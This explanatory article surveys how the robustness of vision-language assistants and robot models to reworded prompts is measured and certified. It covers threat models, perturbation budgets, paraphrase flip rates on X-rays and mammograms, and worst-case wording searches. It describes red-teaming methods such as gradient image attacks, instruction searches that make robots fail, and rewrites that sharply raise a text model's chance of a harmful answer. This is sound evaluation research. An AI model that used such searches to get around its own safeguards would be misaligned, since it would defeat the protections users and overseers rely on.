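# Certifying multimodal assistants against adversarial wording, and whether attacks transfer across phrasings

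## What does it mean for a multimodal assistant to be robust to wording?

A multimodal assistant is a system that takes an image and a typed prompt and answers in text. People use them to ask about photographs, charts, scanned documents and medical images. Each is built on a vision-language model, a neural network trained on images and text together. The assistant is robust to wording if its answer stays the same when someone rewords the prompt without changing its meaning.

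That definition doesn't specify who picks the new wording, whether someone has also tampered with the image, how large a change counts, or what evidence would show whether an assistant is robust. Most of the vocabulary for these questions comes from older work on image classifiers. In 2013, two research groups independently found ways to compute small changes to an input that make a classifier mislabel it, according to a guide to attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute.

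### From a picture and a question to an answer

Most current assistants have three parts. An image encoder divides the picture into small patches and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the patch's content. A connector converts these vectors into "visual" tokens, which the language model takes as input alongside text tokens (words or pieces of words). The language model then writes the answer.

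Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical design, in which the connector is a small two-layer network that merges each 2×2 block of visual features into one visual token. According to *BtsPruner* (2026), other assistants use a single linear map or a more elaborate module that uses a set of queries to extract visual features.

*Vision Inference Former* (2026) summarizes the steps. The encoder E turns an image x into a sequence of vectors, E(x) = [v₁, …, v_N], and the connector c maps these to visual tokens, c(E(x)) = [z₁, …, z_N]. The language model receives the visual tokens and the tokens of the prompt t as one sequence. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one to start the answer, appends it to the sequence and repeats. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) examines MedGemma 4B, a medical model in which each image becomes 256 tokens,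 a 16×16 grid over the picture, placed before the question.

Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, write the assistant as y = f(x, t), where x is the image, t the prompt and y the output text. f is a function only if the assistant always picks the most probable next token. If it draws tokens at random, the same image and prompt can produce different answers, and a careless tester could mistake this variation for sensitivity to wording.

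In this design, the visual tokens c(E(x)) do not depend on t, so rewording the question does not change them. An alteration hidden in the image therefore reaches the language model in the same form whatever the user asks. This makes it possible for an image attack to keep working when the question changes, but whether a given attack does so depends on how the language model combines visual and text tokens.

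### One X-ray, five questions

Let x be a chest X-ray and let t₀ be the question "Is there a pleural effusion?" (a pleural effusion is fluid in the space between the lung and the chest wall). Here are four paraphrases, taken or adapted from Sadanandan and Behzadan and from *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026):

- t₁: "Is pleural effusion present in this chest radiograph?"
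- t₂: "Does the image demonstrate fluid in the pleural space?"
- t₃: "Can you see a pleural effusion?"
- t₄: "You are a radiologist reviewing a chest X-ray. Is there a pleural effusion?"

Sadanandan and Behzadan count two questions as paraphrases only if they have the same yes-or-no answer for every possible chest X-ray. "Can pleural effusion be ruled out?" fails this test because it reverses the correct answer.

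"Can you see any signs of fluid buildup?" is harder to judge. Sadanandan and Behzadan treat it elsewhere in their work as a question about pleural effusion, and many clinicians would take it that way. But fluid can also build up inside the lung tissue. If an X-ray showed only that, the answer would be yes to this question and no to one about pleural effusion, so the wording, taken literally, fails the test. Cases like this matter because a measurement of robustness to wording is only as good as the list of paraphrases it uses.

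"Yes" and "There is a small effusion on the left" are different strings that give the same answer, so let A(y) be the decision that a reader takes from the text y, here yes or no. The assistant is robust on this X-ray, over these five wordings, if A(f(x, tᵢ)) = A(f(x, t₀)) for i = 1, 2, 3 and 4. For longer answers, researchers often use a judge model, a second model that checks whether two texts mean the same thing, and its mistakes affect the result.

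This condition does not require answers to be correct. An assistant that answers "no" to every question about every X-ray satisfies it, so robustness is worth having only alongside accuracy.

### Three problems that look alike

Discussions of "robustness to prompts" run together three situations that call for different experiments.

In *clean-image rewording*, the prompt changes but the X-ray stays as the scanner produced it. The new wording may come from a doctor with no bad intent or from someone searching for a phrase that makes the assistant fail. In both cases, the test is whether f(x, t′) leads to the same decision as f(x, t₀).

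In *altered-image rewording*, an attacker changes the X-ray to x + δ so that the assistant answers t₀ wrongly, and a user who doesn't know this then asks t₂. The attacker controls the image but not the wording. Rewording is the source of the problem when the image is clean, but here it may accidentally help, because the assistant might answer t₂ correctly despite failing on t₀.

In a *joint attack*, the attacker picks δ and t′ together. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) therefore defines separate perturbations for pixels and tokens, each with its own limit.

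An assistant that withstands image changes and paraphrases separately can still fail when the two are combined. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) states the general rule that evidence about one type of change does not establish robustness under every other type. For example, suppose the assistant answers "yes" when its internal score for "yes" exceeds its score for "no", and that on (x, t₀) the gap is 3 points. The worst permitted image change lowers the gap by 2, and so does the worst permitted paraphrase. Either one alone leaves a gap of 1, so the answer stays "yes". If the effects add, both together lower the gap to −1, and the answer changes to "no".

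Conversely, an assistant that withstands every permitted pair (δ, t′) also withstands image changes alone and wording changes alone, because the attacker may leave either input unchanged.

### What the attacker may do and know

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make the model fail. Blur from a patient moving during a scan may also cause a wrong answer, but it isn't adversarial because nobody chose it for that effect.

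A threat model specifies the attacker's goals, knowledge of the system, and capabilities, meaning what the attacker may change and by how much. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that a claim of robustness needs a threat model, because without one the claim is either impossible to refute or trivially false. For example, an attacker without limits could swap in another patient's X-ray.

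An attacker may want any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). The two goals are the same for a yes-or-no question, which has only one wrong answer. They differ when the assistant writes a free-text report and the attacker wants it to include a specific false sentence.

A white-box attacker knows the system fully, including its architecture and parameters. This attacker can compute a gradient, which gives the direction of change for each pixel that makes the wrong answer more likely. The attacker then changes the image in many small steps in those directions, moving it back to the nearest permitted point whenever it exceeds the limit. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and can often only submit inputs and look at the outputs. This attacker has to estimate useful directions from many queries, or build the attack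 on a substitute model and hope that it transfers to the target. NIST calls everything in between gray-box.

Robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to black-box ones, but the reverse does not hold, so Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to assume that the attacker knows how the system and its defences work. For a multimodal assistant, this assumption does not specify whether the attacker also knows the user's question. Someone who posts an altered picture online may have all of the model's parameters but not know what a stranger will ask about the picture.

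### How large is a change?

The perturbation budget is the largest change the threat model allows. For images, it is written as D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D is a distance and ε is a number fixed in advance.

Suppose three neighbouring pixels have grey levels 100, 120 and 140, on the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). An attacker changes them to 104, 117 and 140, so the differences are +4, −3 and 0. The *largest pixel change*, written L∞, is 4. The *Euclidean distance*, written L2, is the square root of 16 + 9 + 0, which is 5. Many papers rescale grey levels to run from 0 to 1, which makes the two figures about 0.016 and 0.020.

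The largest pixel change (L∞) and the Euclidean distance hardly differ on three pixels, but they can differ greatly on a whole image. Suppose an attacker shifts every pixel of a 224×224 grey image by 4 levels. The L∞ distance is 4, while the Euclidean distance is 4 × √50,176 = 896, or 3.5 when pixel values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If the attacker turns a single pixel from black to white, both distances are 1 on that scale. A Euclidean budget of 1 therefore allows the single-pixel change but not the uniform shift, and an L∞ budget of 4 grey levels does the opposite. To compare a guarantee in one distance with an attack in the other, we have to convert between them. On this image, a Euclidean guarantee of 1 covers uniform shifts of only about 1.1 grey levels.

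Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that neither distance matches what real attackers do. They defend such budgets because a system that fails within them will almost certainly fail in more realistic conditions too.

For text, the usual measure is the *number of changed tokens*, counting each replacement, insertion or deletion as one. For simplicity, we treat each word and the question mark as one token, so t₀ has six. Replacing "a" with either "any" or "no" changes one token, but "any" keeps the meaning while "no" reverses the question. Getting from t₀ to t₁ takes seven changes (deleting "there" and "a", and inserting "present in this chest radiograph"), even though both questions mean the same thing.

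The token count therefore limits how much an attacker may edit but is a poor guide to meaning. If a pixel budget is small enough, it is reasonable to assume that the X-ray still shows what it showed before. A token budget doesn't justify the same assumption about text, so a threat model for wording needs a further condition, such as the paraphrase test above. NIST notes this requirement and another difficulty, which is that text is discrete. There is no halfway point between "a" and "any", so an attacker cannot change a word by a tiny amount as they can a pixel. Trying every variant is also impractical, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, t₀ has 299,994 variants with one replacement and about 37.5 billion with exactly two.

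### Three grades of evidence

If a hospital is told that an assistant is robust on questions about pleural effusion, the conclusions the hospital can draw depend on how that robustness was established.

The method that takes the least effort is a *sampled test*. The tester collects wordings from a source, such as colleagues or a language model that writes paraphrases, and counts how often the decision changes. This count gives an estimate of how often failures occur among wordings from that source. If 300 independent draws produce no change, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. Such tests easily miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a fault that occurs one time in a billion.

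A *worst-case search* uses an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts the image or the prompt to push the assistant towards a wrong answer. If it succeeds, it proves that a failure exists within the budget, and anyone can check the example by running it again. If it doesn't, the tester has learned only that this search found no failure with this much effort. Robustness shown in this way can fail under a stronger attack, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes in an overview of deep learning theory.

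A *certificate* is a proof that no change within the budget alters the decision. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) defines it by the procedure that issues it, which must return "not verified" if a harmful perturbation exists within the budget. A deterministic procedure always does so, and a probabilistic one does so with a stated probability, such as 99.9%. The remaining 0.1% is the chance that random sampling leads the procedure to issue a certificate wrongly, not the share of perturbations that change the decision.

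An input can be "not verified" even when no attack exists, because the method of proof may be too loose to show that the assistant is robust on it. Li and colleagues describe attacks and verification as approaching the same quantity from two sides. Suppose an assistant reads 100 X-rays correctly. If a search finds successful attacks on 30 of them and a deterministic procedure certifies 45, for the same system and the same budget, then the assistant is robust on between 45 and 70 of the X-rays, with 25 undecided.

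Robustness can sometimes be proved simply by checking every case. If the threat model allows only the five wordings t₀ to t₄, with the image fixed, and the assistant always picks the most probable token, then five runs prove whether it is robust. If the claim is about how doctors in general phrase the question, the same five runs are only a very small sample. Images have too many possible versions to check this way. If each pixel can change by up to 4 grey levels in either direction, it can take nine values, and the number of possible versions of a 224×224 X-ray has nearly 48,000 digits. Certificates for large models therefore rely on indirect arguments, especially randomized smoothing, which runs the model on many noisy copies of the image and returns the most common answer.

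Classical certificates are also "pointwise" (*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, 2026), meaning that each one covers a single input and its surroundings. For a multimodal assistant, the input includes the prompt. When Seferis and colleagues certify an answer, they hold the prompt t fixed and vary only the image x, so a certificate for an X-ray with "Is there a pleural effusion?" does not cover the same X-ray with "Does the image demonstrate fluid in the pleural space?"

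## How often does an honest rewording change the answer?

Assistants often change their answers when users ask the same thing in other words, so a certificate for a single wording is not enough. In tests from 2025 and 2026, rewording changed 3% to 38% of a model's answers, depending on the model, the kind of rewording and how the testers counted.

All of these tests use a sample of paraphrases and unaltered images, with no attacker. None includes a search for the worst wording, so an answer that stays the same across ten paraphrases may still change on an eleventh. Testing models with paraphrases predates today's assistants. Sadanandan and Behzadan cite a 2019 paper by Shah and colleagues on the question-answering models of that time.

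### Building a test

Language models now write most of the paraphrases. For PSF-Med, a benchmark of questions about chest X-rays, Sadanandan and Behzadan used GPT-4 to write five or six rewordings of each question. They then used GPT-5-mini to remove any rewording that didn't keep the same answer as the original, including 93.3% of those that used negation. This left 92,856 paraphrases of 26,850 questions.

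To check the judge, the researchers gave 500 of the pairs to Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from another developer, which agreed on 458 of them (91.6%). They acknowledge that a formal human review would be stronger. The two models disagreed on 8.4% of pairs, more than twice the flip rate of the most stable assistant in the study. A faulty pair doesn't always produce a flip, because two different questions can have the same answer for a given X-ray, but a flip rate of a few percent may still partly reflect bad paraphrases.

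In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) used a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to write ten "semantically equivalent" variants of each question. They describe no separate check of the variants. Some variants may therefore have changed the question's meaning, and some of the changed answers they counted may be correct.

Changing very little also reduces the risk of altering a question's meaning. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (Nam, Fensore and colleagues, 2026) only replaced specialist terms with neutral ones, such as "mammogram" with "image". This almost certainly keeps the meaning, but it covers few of the ways doctors' questions differ.

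The tester also needs a rule for comparing answers, which is easy if the assistant picks from a fixed list. For free text, Sadanandan and Behzadan looked for words such as "present" and "absent", and excluded answers they couldn't sort into yes or no, such as "possibly". The excluded share ranged from 3.2% to 8.7%, depending on the model. If an assistant answers "no" to one wording and "possibly" to another, a doctor gets two different answers, but this method doesn't count them as a flip.

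### Flip rate and consistency

For an image x and a question q with paraphrases p₁, …, pₖ, the question *flips* if at least one paraphrase changes the decision, so that A(f(x, pⱼ)) ≠ A(f(x, q)) for some j. The flip rate is the share of questions that flip. Some researchers instead report a per-paraphrase flip rate, the share of all paraphrases that change the decision. *Consistency* usually means the share of paraphrases that leave the decision unchanged, which is one minus the per-paraphrase flip rate.

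The two flip rates can differ widely. If each of ten paraphrases has an independent 5% chance of changing the answer, the per-paraphrase rate is 5%, but about 40% of questions (1 − 0.95¹⁰) flip on at least one paraphrase. To interpret a flip rate, we need to know which of the two it is and how many paraphrases each question had.

Both rates also treat one wording as the original. Sadanandan and Behzadan instead compared every pair of wordings for 500 questions, and the models ranked in the same order.

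Rosenfeld and colleagues use entropy to measure how evenly the answers split. If pₐ is the share of wordings that produce answer a, the entropy is H = −Σ pₐ log pₐ, which is zero only if every wording gives the same answer. With eleven wordings and natural logarithms, a 10–1 split has an entropy of 0.30 and a 6–5 split has 0.69. The flip rate is the same in both cases, although with the 6–5 split the assistant's answer is close to a coin toss.

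Accuracy can't replace any of these measures. Here are eight made-up X-rays with an assistant's answers to two wordings:

| X-ray | Correct answer | "Is there a pleural effusion?" | "Can you see a pleural effusion?" | Changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 2 | no | no | no | no |
| 3 | no | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | **yes** |
| 5 | no | no | yes | **yes** |
| 6 | yes | no | yes | **yes** |
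| 7 | no | yes | no | **yes** |
| 8 | yes | no | no | no |

The assistant gets five of the eight X-rays right with either wording, so its accuracy is 62.5% both times. But the rewording changes half of its answers. X-rays 4 and 5 go from right to wrong, while 6 and 7 go from wrong to right, so the changes cancel out in the total.

An assistant's accuracy limits how often rewording a question can change its answer. Two different answers to the same question can't both be right, so whenever the answer changes, at least one of the two is wrong. The share of answers that change between two wordings is therefore at most the sum of the two error rates. An assistant that is right 95% of the time with each wording can change at most 10% of its answers, and one that is right 62.5% of the time can change at most 75%.

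### Results on everyday images

*PARC* (Schmalfuss, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, on seven multiple-choice datasets with 11 variations of the question or the image. Three reword the question without changing its meaning. For example, "Which animal has longer fur?" becomes an instruction ("State which animal has longer fur."), a shorter question ("Which fur is longer?") or a wordier one ("In the presented picture, which animal has longer fur?").

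The calibrated score adjusts consistency for guessing. If s is the observed agreement and r is the agreement expected from random answers, it equals (s − r)/(1 − r) when s is at least r. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for guessing. Averaged over all models and datasets, the score was 0.78 for instructions, 0.73 for shorter questions and 0.63 for wordier ones.

With two options, random answers agree half the time, so r = 0.5. On the two datasets where wordier questions scored lowest, the calibrated score was 0.49, which converts back to 74.5% agreement. Adding a few uninformative words therefore changed about one answer in four.

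Antonyms and negations scored lower still, at 0.09 and 0.35, but they change the meaning of the question. For example, "Which animal has shorter fur?" reverses the correct answer, so a consistent model should change its answer. The low scores mean that the models often repeated their old answer, even though the same models are too sensitive to wording in other cases.

Larger models were more consistent than smaller ones of the same family, although the choice of family mattered more than size.

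In an example from Rosenfeld and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B looked at a photograph and answered "yes" to "Are there two monarch butterflies in the image?" but "no" to "Does the image show two monarch butterflies?" On NaturalBench, a set of 7,600 items with deliberately tricky questions about ordinary photographs, at least one of ten rephrasings changed the model's answer on 33% of items.

The model was right on 85% of the stable items, where its answer never changed with the wording, compared with 78.7% of all items. This implies an accuracy of about 66% on the unstable items. A changed answer is therefore a useful warning of an error, but the model was still wrong on 15% of the stable items.

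### Results on medical images

Sadanandan and Behzadan tested models on the same questions about chest X-rays from a Boston hospital and found flip rates from 3.3% to 36.8%. They define the flip rate per question but label these results as per paraphrase, so the rates are hard to compare with those from other studies.

The most stable model was a version of MedGemma-4B with extra training, but its accuracy was only 40.0% on X-rays from Spain, compared with 84.3% on the Boston X-rays. A lighter form of extra training, which adjusted only five of the model's 34 layers, gave a flip rate of 4.2% in Boston and kept 82.1% accuracy in Spain. The larger MedGemma-27B had a higher flip rate in Boston than MedGemma-4B (10.6% against 6.7%).

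GPT-5-mini flipped on 19.3% of questions and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 22.8%, but both were tested only on the 500 questions that caused the most flips across models, so these rates are a poor guide to how often they flip on ordinary questions.

The flip rate depended heavily on the kind of rewording. Replacing a term with a synonym, such as "pneumothorax" with "collapsed lung", caused flips 6–8% of the time, and rearranging the sentence caused them 10–15% of the time. Changing how the question asks about presence or absence, such as from "Is there X?" to "Is there any sign of X?" or "Can X be identified?", caused the most, at 25–35%. The equivalence of these paraphrases is also the easiest to dispute. A radiologist could reasonably see a sign of pneumonia on an X-ray and still decline to say that there is pneumonia, so some of these flips may be sensible responses to a slightly different question.

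Sadanandan and Behzadan also looked for a cause inside MedGemma-4B. They found an internal feature that is strongly active for formal questions ("Is there radiographic evidence of cardiomegaly?") and nearly inactive for casual ones ("Does this show a big heart?"). When it is active, the model is more likely to answer "no". They removed the feature's contribution to the change in 158 clear flips. This fully reversed 23 of them, so the feature is one cause among several. Switching it off for every question reduced the flip rate from 15.6% to 10.8% and lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points.

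They also tried rewriting every question into the template "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?", but the flip rate fell only to 12.4%. If the rewriting always worked, all paraphrases of a question would become the same string, and a model that always picks the most probable token would never flip. The remaining flips must come from questions that the template didn't fit or that the rewriting step handled inconsistently.

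Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Language Adds, and at What Cost*, gave four systems multiple-choice pathology questions about microscope slides of tissue. Paraphrasing changed the answer on 8–23% of items, but the change in accuracy was too small to distinguish from zero for any of the four. When they also varied the framing sentence or added a line giving the model a persona, 25% of the answers changed.

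Nam and colleagues found the same pattern in mammography, with far more items. They asked four models to grade breast density on a four-step scale and to assign a BI-RADS category, the standard code doctors use to decide whether a patient needs a follow-up or a biopsy. The rewording only neutralized specialist terms, but it changed 3–38% of the density answers and 5–22% of the BI-RADS answers, depending on the model.

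InternVL3-8B had the highest figure for density, 37.6%, and its results closely resemble those in the made-up table. The rewording turned 675 right answers wrong and 731 wrong answers right, so accuracy rose by only 1.3 points. The changes cancelled out less for MedGemma-4B, which lost 544 right answers on density and gained 303, a drop of 5.4 points.

These models were weak to begin with. On BI-RADS, none did as well as always choosing the most common category. Many of the changes replaced one wrong answer with another, so these results don't show that a competent mammography system would be equally unstable.

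### Changing the format is a different test

"What color is the car?", "Is the car red?" and "Is the car (A) red or (B) blue?" aren't paraphrases in the sense used here, although all three require looking at the car. The second and third suggest answers, and the expected reply changes from "red" to "yes" or "A". A flip rate that mixes these format changes with rewording is hard to interpret.

Fan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Tinted Frames*, measured the effect of question format separately. They took open questions that a model had answered correctly and asked for the same information in yes-or-no and multiple-choice form. An item counts as inconsistent if the model gets either version wrong. On GQA, a general benchmark of questions about photographs, several models were inconsistent on more than 15% of items. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the rate on individual tasks reached 26% on GQA and 38% on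 SeedBench, another general benchmark. Counting and spatial relations were among the worst tasks.

The test includes only questions the model first answered correctly, so it counts only changes from right to wrong. It leaves out items that the model gets wrong as an open question and right as a yes-or-no question, so these rates aren't comparable with the flip rates above.

Fan and colleagues also estimated how much the model uses each part of the image when answering. On GQA, the region containing the object asked about received 19% of this attention for open questions, but only about 12% for yes-or-no questions and 13% for multiple-choice questions. This suggests that a closed question can lead a model to rely less on the image.

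When Nam and colleagues shuffled the answer options and added fillers such as "Not Assessable", 40–99% of the answers changed, far more than after rewording. The new order alone doesn't explain this, because Qwen2-VL-7B, which had the highest figure, mostly switched to one of the added options.

### Some questions are stable

At least one test found only mild instability. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, showed models pictures of objects in unusual colors, such as a blue banana, and asked for the color in eight ways, from "What color is the banana?" to "Looking at the image, what color would you say the banana is?" Across three models, with 100 pictures each, the outcome matched that of the baseline wording 93.9% of the time.

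These conditions favor stability. The question is about as simple as a visual question can be. The researchers recorded only whether the model's internal score was higher for the color in the picture or for the object's usual color, not its full answer, so they would have missed a shift towards a third color.

Even so, only 81.7% of the pictures gave the same outcome for all eight wordings. If changes occurred at random, 93.9% agreement on each of seven rewordings would leave 64% of the pictures fully stable. The actual figure is higher because the changes cluster on certain pictures. This result is therefore closer to that of Rosenfeld and colleagues than it first appears. Here, 18% of items changed at least once over eight wordings of an easy question, compared with 33% in their study over eleven wordings of harder ones.

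Larger models were not always more stable on this test. Qwen2-VL-72B agreed with its baseline 93% of the time, but InternVL2-26B did so only 80% of the time, and even ordinary openings such as "Can you tell me" changed some of its answers.

### Is a stable answer based on the image?

Stability can also come from ignoring the image. To find out how far it does, Sadanandan and Behzadan replaced the X-ray with a uniform grey picture and, in a separate test, with another patient's X-ray. They used questions that ask whether a finding is present:

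| Model | Flip rate | Same answer with a grey picture | Different answer with another patient's X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 9.4% | 85.0% | 19.6% |
| MedGemma-4B | 18.2% | 66.4% | 30.8% |
| CheXagent | 28.1% | 71.2% | 26.4% |

MedGemma-27B changes its answer least often when a question is reworded, and it also depends least on the image. Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that some of its consistency may come from language patterns rather than from reading the X-ray, and they suggest a tension between consistency and use of the image.

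The figures can't show that a model ignores the image without a baseline. If 80% of X-rays lack the finding in question, two randomly chosen patients have the same correct answer 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, so even a perfect reader would change its answer on only 32% of the swaps. A model that changes its answer on 30% of them could therefore be reading the X-rays well.

The evidence for a general trade-off is also weak. It comes from three models, and CheXagent, which changes its answers most often, isn't the one that relies most on the image. The two MedGemma models rank in the opposite order in the study's main results for the same hospital, with the smaller one more stable. The grounding test used 2,499 questions, but the filtered benchmark has only 956 of this type from that hospital, so the two sets of results probably come from different versions of the data.

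There is much stronger evidence that a particular model can be stable without using the image. When Zhang and colleagues reworded questions for four systems, the pathology assistant SlideChat was the most stable. On a related set of 1,227 questions, it was right 74.82% of the time with the slide and 74.41% without it. SlideChat's underlying language model scored 43.52% without a slide, barely above the 40.7% from always choosing the most common letter. SlideChat had evidently learned from its training data which answers tend to be correct.

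MedGemma-4B did something similar in mammography. When Nam and colleagues gave it a blank picture, an unrelated photograph or no picture, it always assigned a BI-RADS category, even though "None of the above" was an option. InternVL3-8B chose "None of the above" in 91% of such cases. It also changed the most density answers after rewording, which fits the idea of a trade-off, but noticing that a mammogram is missing is much easier than reading one.

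There is some evidence that stability and use of the image can improve together. When Sadanandan and Behzadan switched off the formality feature in MedGemma-4B, the model changed its answers less often under rewording and relied slightly more on the image. The share of answers that stayed the same with a grey image in place of the X-ray fell from 66.4% to 63.1%, and the share that changed with another patient's X-ray rose from 30.8% to 32.4%.

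## What does a search for the worst wording prove?

The flip rates above come from at most ten rewordings per question. Thousands of users will produce many more, and someone who wants the assistant to fail can keep trying until it does.

In the earlier example, each paraphrase had an independent 5% chance of changing the answer, so about 40% of questions flipped within ten paraphrases. The share for k paraphrases is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 92% for fifty and 99.4% for a hundred. An assistant that looks stable on average can therefore fail on nearly every question if someone tries fifty paraphrases of each.

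This calculation treats all questions as equally fragile, but flips tend to cluster on certain questions. Suppose half of the questions never flip and the other half flip 10% of the time. The average is still 5%, but testers who make fifty tries per question will find a flip on only about half of them. Testers have to measure the worst case because they can't work it out from the average.

One measure is *worst-of-k accuracy*, the share of questions that the assistant gets right under all k wordings. It cannot rise as k grows, so it means little unless the tester states k. The name can also mislead, because the "worst@k" score in *Beyond High-Entropy Exploration* (2025) takes the worst of k answers to a single prompt, without changing the wording.

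### Rare but very bad wordings

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated how the probability of a harmful answer from text-only models changes with the wording of a request. They had another model write 25 ordinary rewrites of each of 309 harmful requests, with no attempt to trick the target. On one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the probability for Llama-3.1-8B was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewrite, so a tester who used only the original would almost certainly have seen no harmful answer.

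The worst-of-k formula extends to this case. Let F(τ) be the share of wordings whose failure probability is at most τ. The chance that n randomly drawn wordings include at least one with a failure probability above τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of their rewrites, and the estimate predicted the worst cases among the other 70% well. Prediction is harder when the target set is much larger than the test sample. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) used 100 to 1,000 test queries to predict the worst of 10,000 or more. For the worst of 10,000, the average error on a logarithmic scale was 2.15 with 100 test queries and 1.29 with 1,000.

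Such forecasts assume that future wordings come from the same source as the tested ones. That may be reasonable for ordinary users, but an attacker, like a search algorithm, tries more wordings similar to those that came close to working.

### Searching among natural wordings

A search needs a score to improve and a rule about what it may change. The rule may allow only wordings a person could plausibly use for the same request, or any text at all.

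Researchers have paid much less attention to wording than to images. Of the 65 works that Jain and colleagues compare in detail, only 7 leave images and video unchanged. Some of the clearest evidence on natural wordings comes from robots run by vision-language-action models, which take a camera image and a typed instruction and produce movements instead of text. The robots' failures are easy to score because a simulator can check whether they completed a task, such as putting a pot on the stove.

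*Red Teaming Language-Conditioned Robot Models via Vision Language Models* presents an early method, Embodied Red Teaming, in which a vision-language model proposes instructions, receives feedback on which ones made the robot fail, and then proposes more. Tong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Linguistic Fragility in Vision-Language-Action Models via Diversity-Aware Red Teaming*, instead trained a model to write instructions, rewarding it for failures in the simulator while keeping the instructions varied. Average task success fell from 93.33% to 5.85%, but this drop measures robustness to rewording only if the new instructions still describe the same task.

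A search that rewards only failure may drift away from the task. Srikanth, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation for Robust Robot Policies*, tried to prevent this by changing the score. Their search maximizes p(1 − p), where p is the robot's success rate with an instruction. This score is highest when the robot succeeds half the time and zero when it always fails. They chose it because they expected the most damaging instructions to be unrealistic. The search also looks for the best-scoring instruction in each of eight styles, such as slang or needless adverbs. In a user study, people found the resulting instructions more natural than those from earlier methods.

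The score makes sense for Srikanth and colleagues, who wanted realistic instructions for retraining the robot. But a search that uses this score isn't a search for the worst wording, because a perfectly natural instruction that failed every time would score zero.

### The robot that could "fire up" a stove but not "turn on" one

Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, looked for *single-edit swings*, which they define as pairs of instructions that differ by one edit and call for the same result but have significantly different success rates. They tested two robot models in simulation, running each instruction 72 times on π0 and 50 times on π0.5.

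In one scene, π0.5 succeeded 100% of the time with "fire up the stove" and 6% of the time with "turn on the stove". Few people would have guessed that the plainer instruction would do worse. "Switch on the stove" also worked every time, but "switch on the hot plate" worked only 2% of the time. Changing "Pepsi" to "pepsi" raised π0's success rate by 44 percentage points, even though its developers had trained it on rephrased instructions to make it less sensitive to wording.

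Some edits helped on one task and hurt on another. Adding "purple" before "eggplant" raised π0's score by 61 points on one task and lowered it by 30 on another. A tester who tried the edit on only one of these tasks would learn little about its effect on the other.

Watts and Cui tested 426 pairs for π0.5 and counted a difference as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. They didn't correct for the number of tests, so they expected about 21 false positives. The stove result isn't one of them, because 50 successes out of 50 against 3 out of 50 would be significant even with a threshold 426 times stricter.

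Luck matters more for weaker results. On tasks that were part of π0.5's final training, 44% of the pairs showed a significant swing, far more than chance would produce. On other tasks, 5% did, about what we would expect if the wording made no difference.

In a second check, Watts and Cui looked for ambiguous instructions, because the scenes contain several objects and a general word such as "bottle" may fit more than one of them. They removed 8 of the 23 significant sets for π0.5, about a third, because the losing instruction was ambiguous. The ambiguity was another plausible explanation for these apparent wording failures.

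### Why look for the best wording?

Watts and Cui also searched for the best wording for each task. A vision-language model wrote 16 rephrasings, the researchers scored them in simulation, and the model used the scores to write 16 more, for three rounds in total. The researchers then kept the instruction with the highest success rate.

Picking a winner this way biases its measured success rate upward. Suppose all 48 instructions had a true success rate of 50% and each got 36 runs. By luck alone, the best would score about 68% and the worst about 32%. Watts and Cui therefore ran π0's winning instructions again, including on arrangements of objects not used in the selection, and the advantage remained. A search for the worst wording needs the same precaution whenever failures are partly random.

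A search for the best wording is useful even to someone who cares only about failures. The range for a task is the highest success rate minus the lowest, over all wordings with the same meaning. No one can test every wording, but the difference between any two wordings' measured success rates gives a minimum for the range, and finding a better wording raises that minimum just as finding a worse one does. On the tasks from its final training, π0.5 succeeded 99% of the time with the best instructions found and 47% of the time with deliberately convoluted ones, so the average range is at least about 52 points. The 47% is an average over the convoluted wordings, so the worst of them must do at least as badly.

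The search also showed that some wordings make a difference on tasks outside the final training, an effect that was not apparent from an ordinary comparison of phrasings. On these tasks, π0.5 succeeded 52% of the time with the standard instruction, 50% with natural rephrasings and 48% with convoluted ones, but 66% with the best instructions the search found.

A high success rate with the best wording also helps to explain a failure. If a robot fails with "turn on the stove", it may be unable to turn the knob. But if it succeeds every time with "fire up the stove", it can turn the knob, so the wording must have caused the failure.

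The same comparison is possible for text. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) reports that Llama-2-13b-chat's best answer to a set of equivalent prompts could score twice as high for quality as its worst. But it remains difficult to find the worst paraphrase that keeps the meaning.

Convoluted wording isn't always a good substitute for a search, because prompts labeled "adversarial" aren't necessarily harder than what people normally say. Watts and Cui asked 37 people, aged 11 to 85, to watch videos of the tasks and request them in their own words. π0 succeeded 23.0% of the time with these requests and 24.5% with the convoluted ones, which a language model had written without testing them on the robot.

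### Adding text that nobody would write

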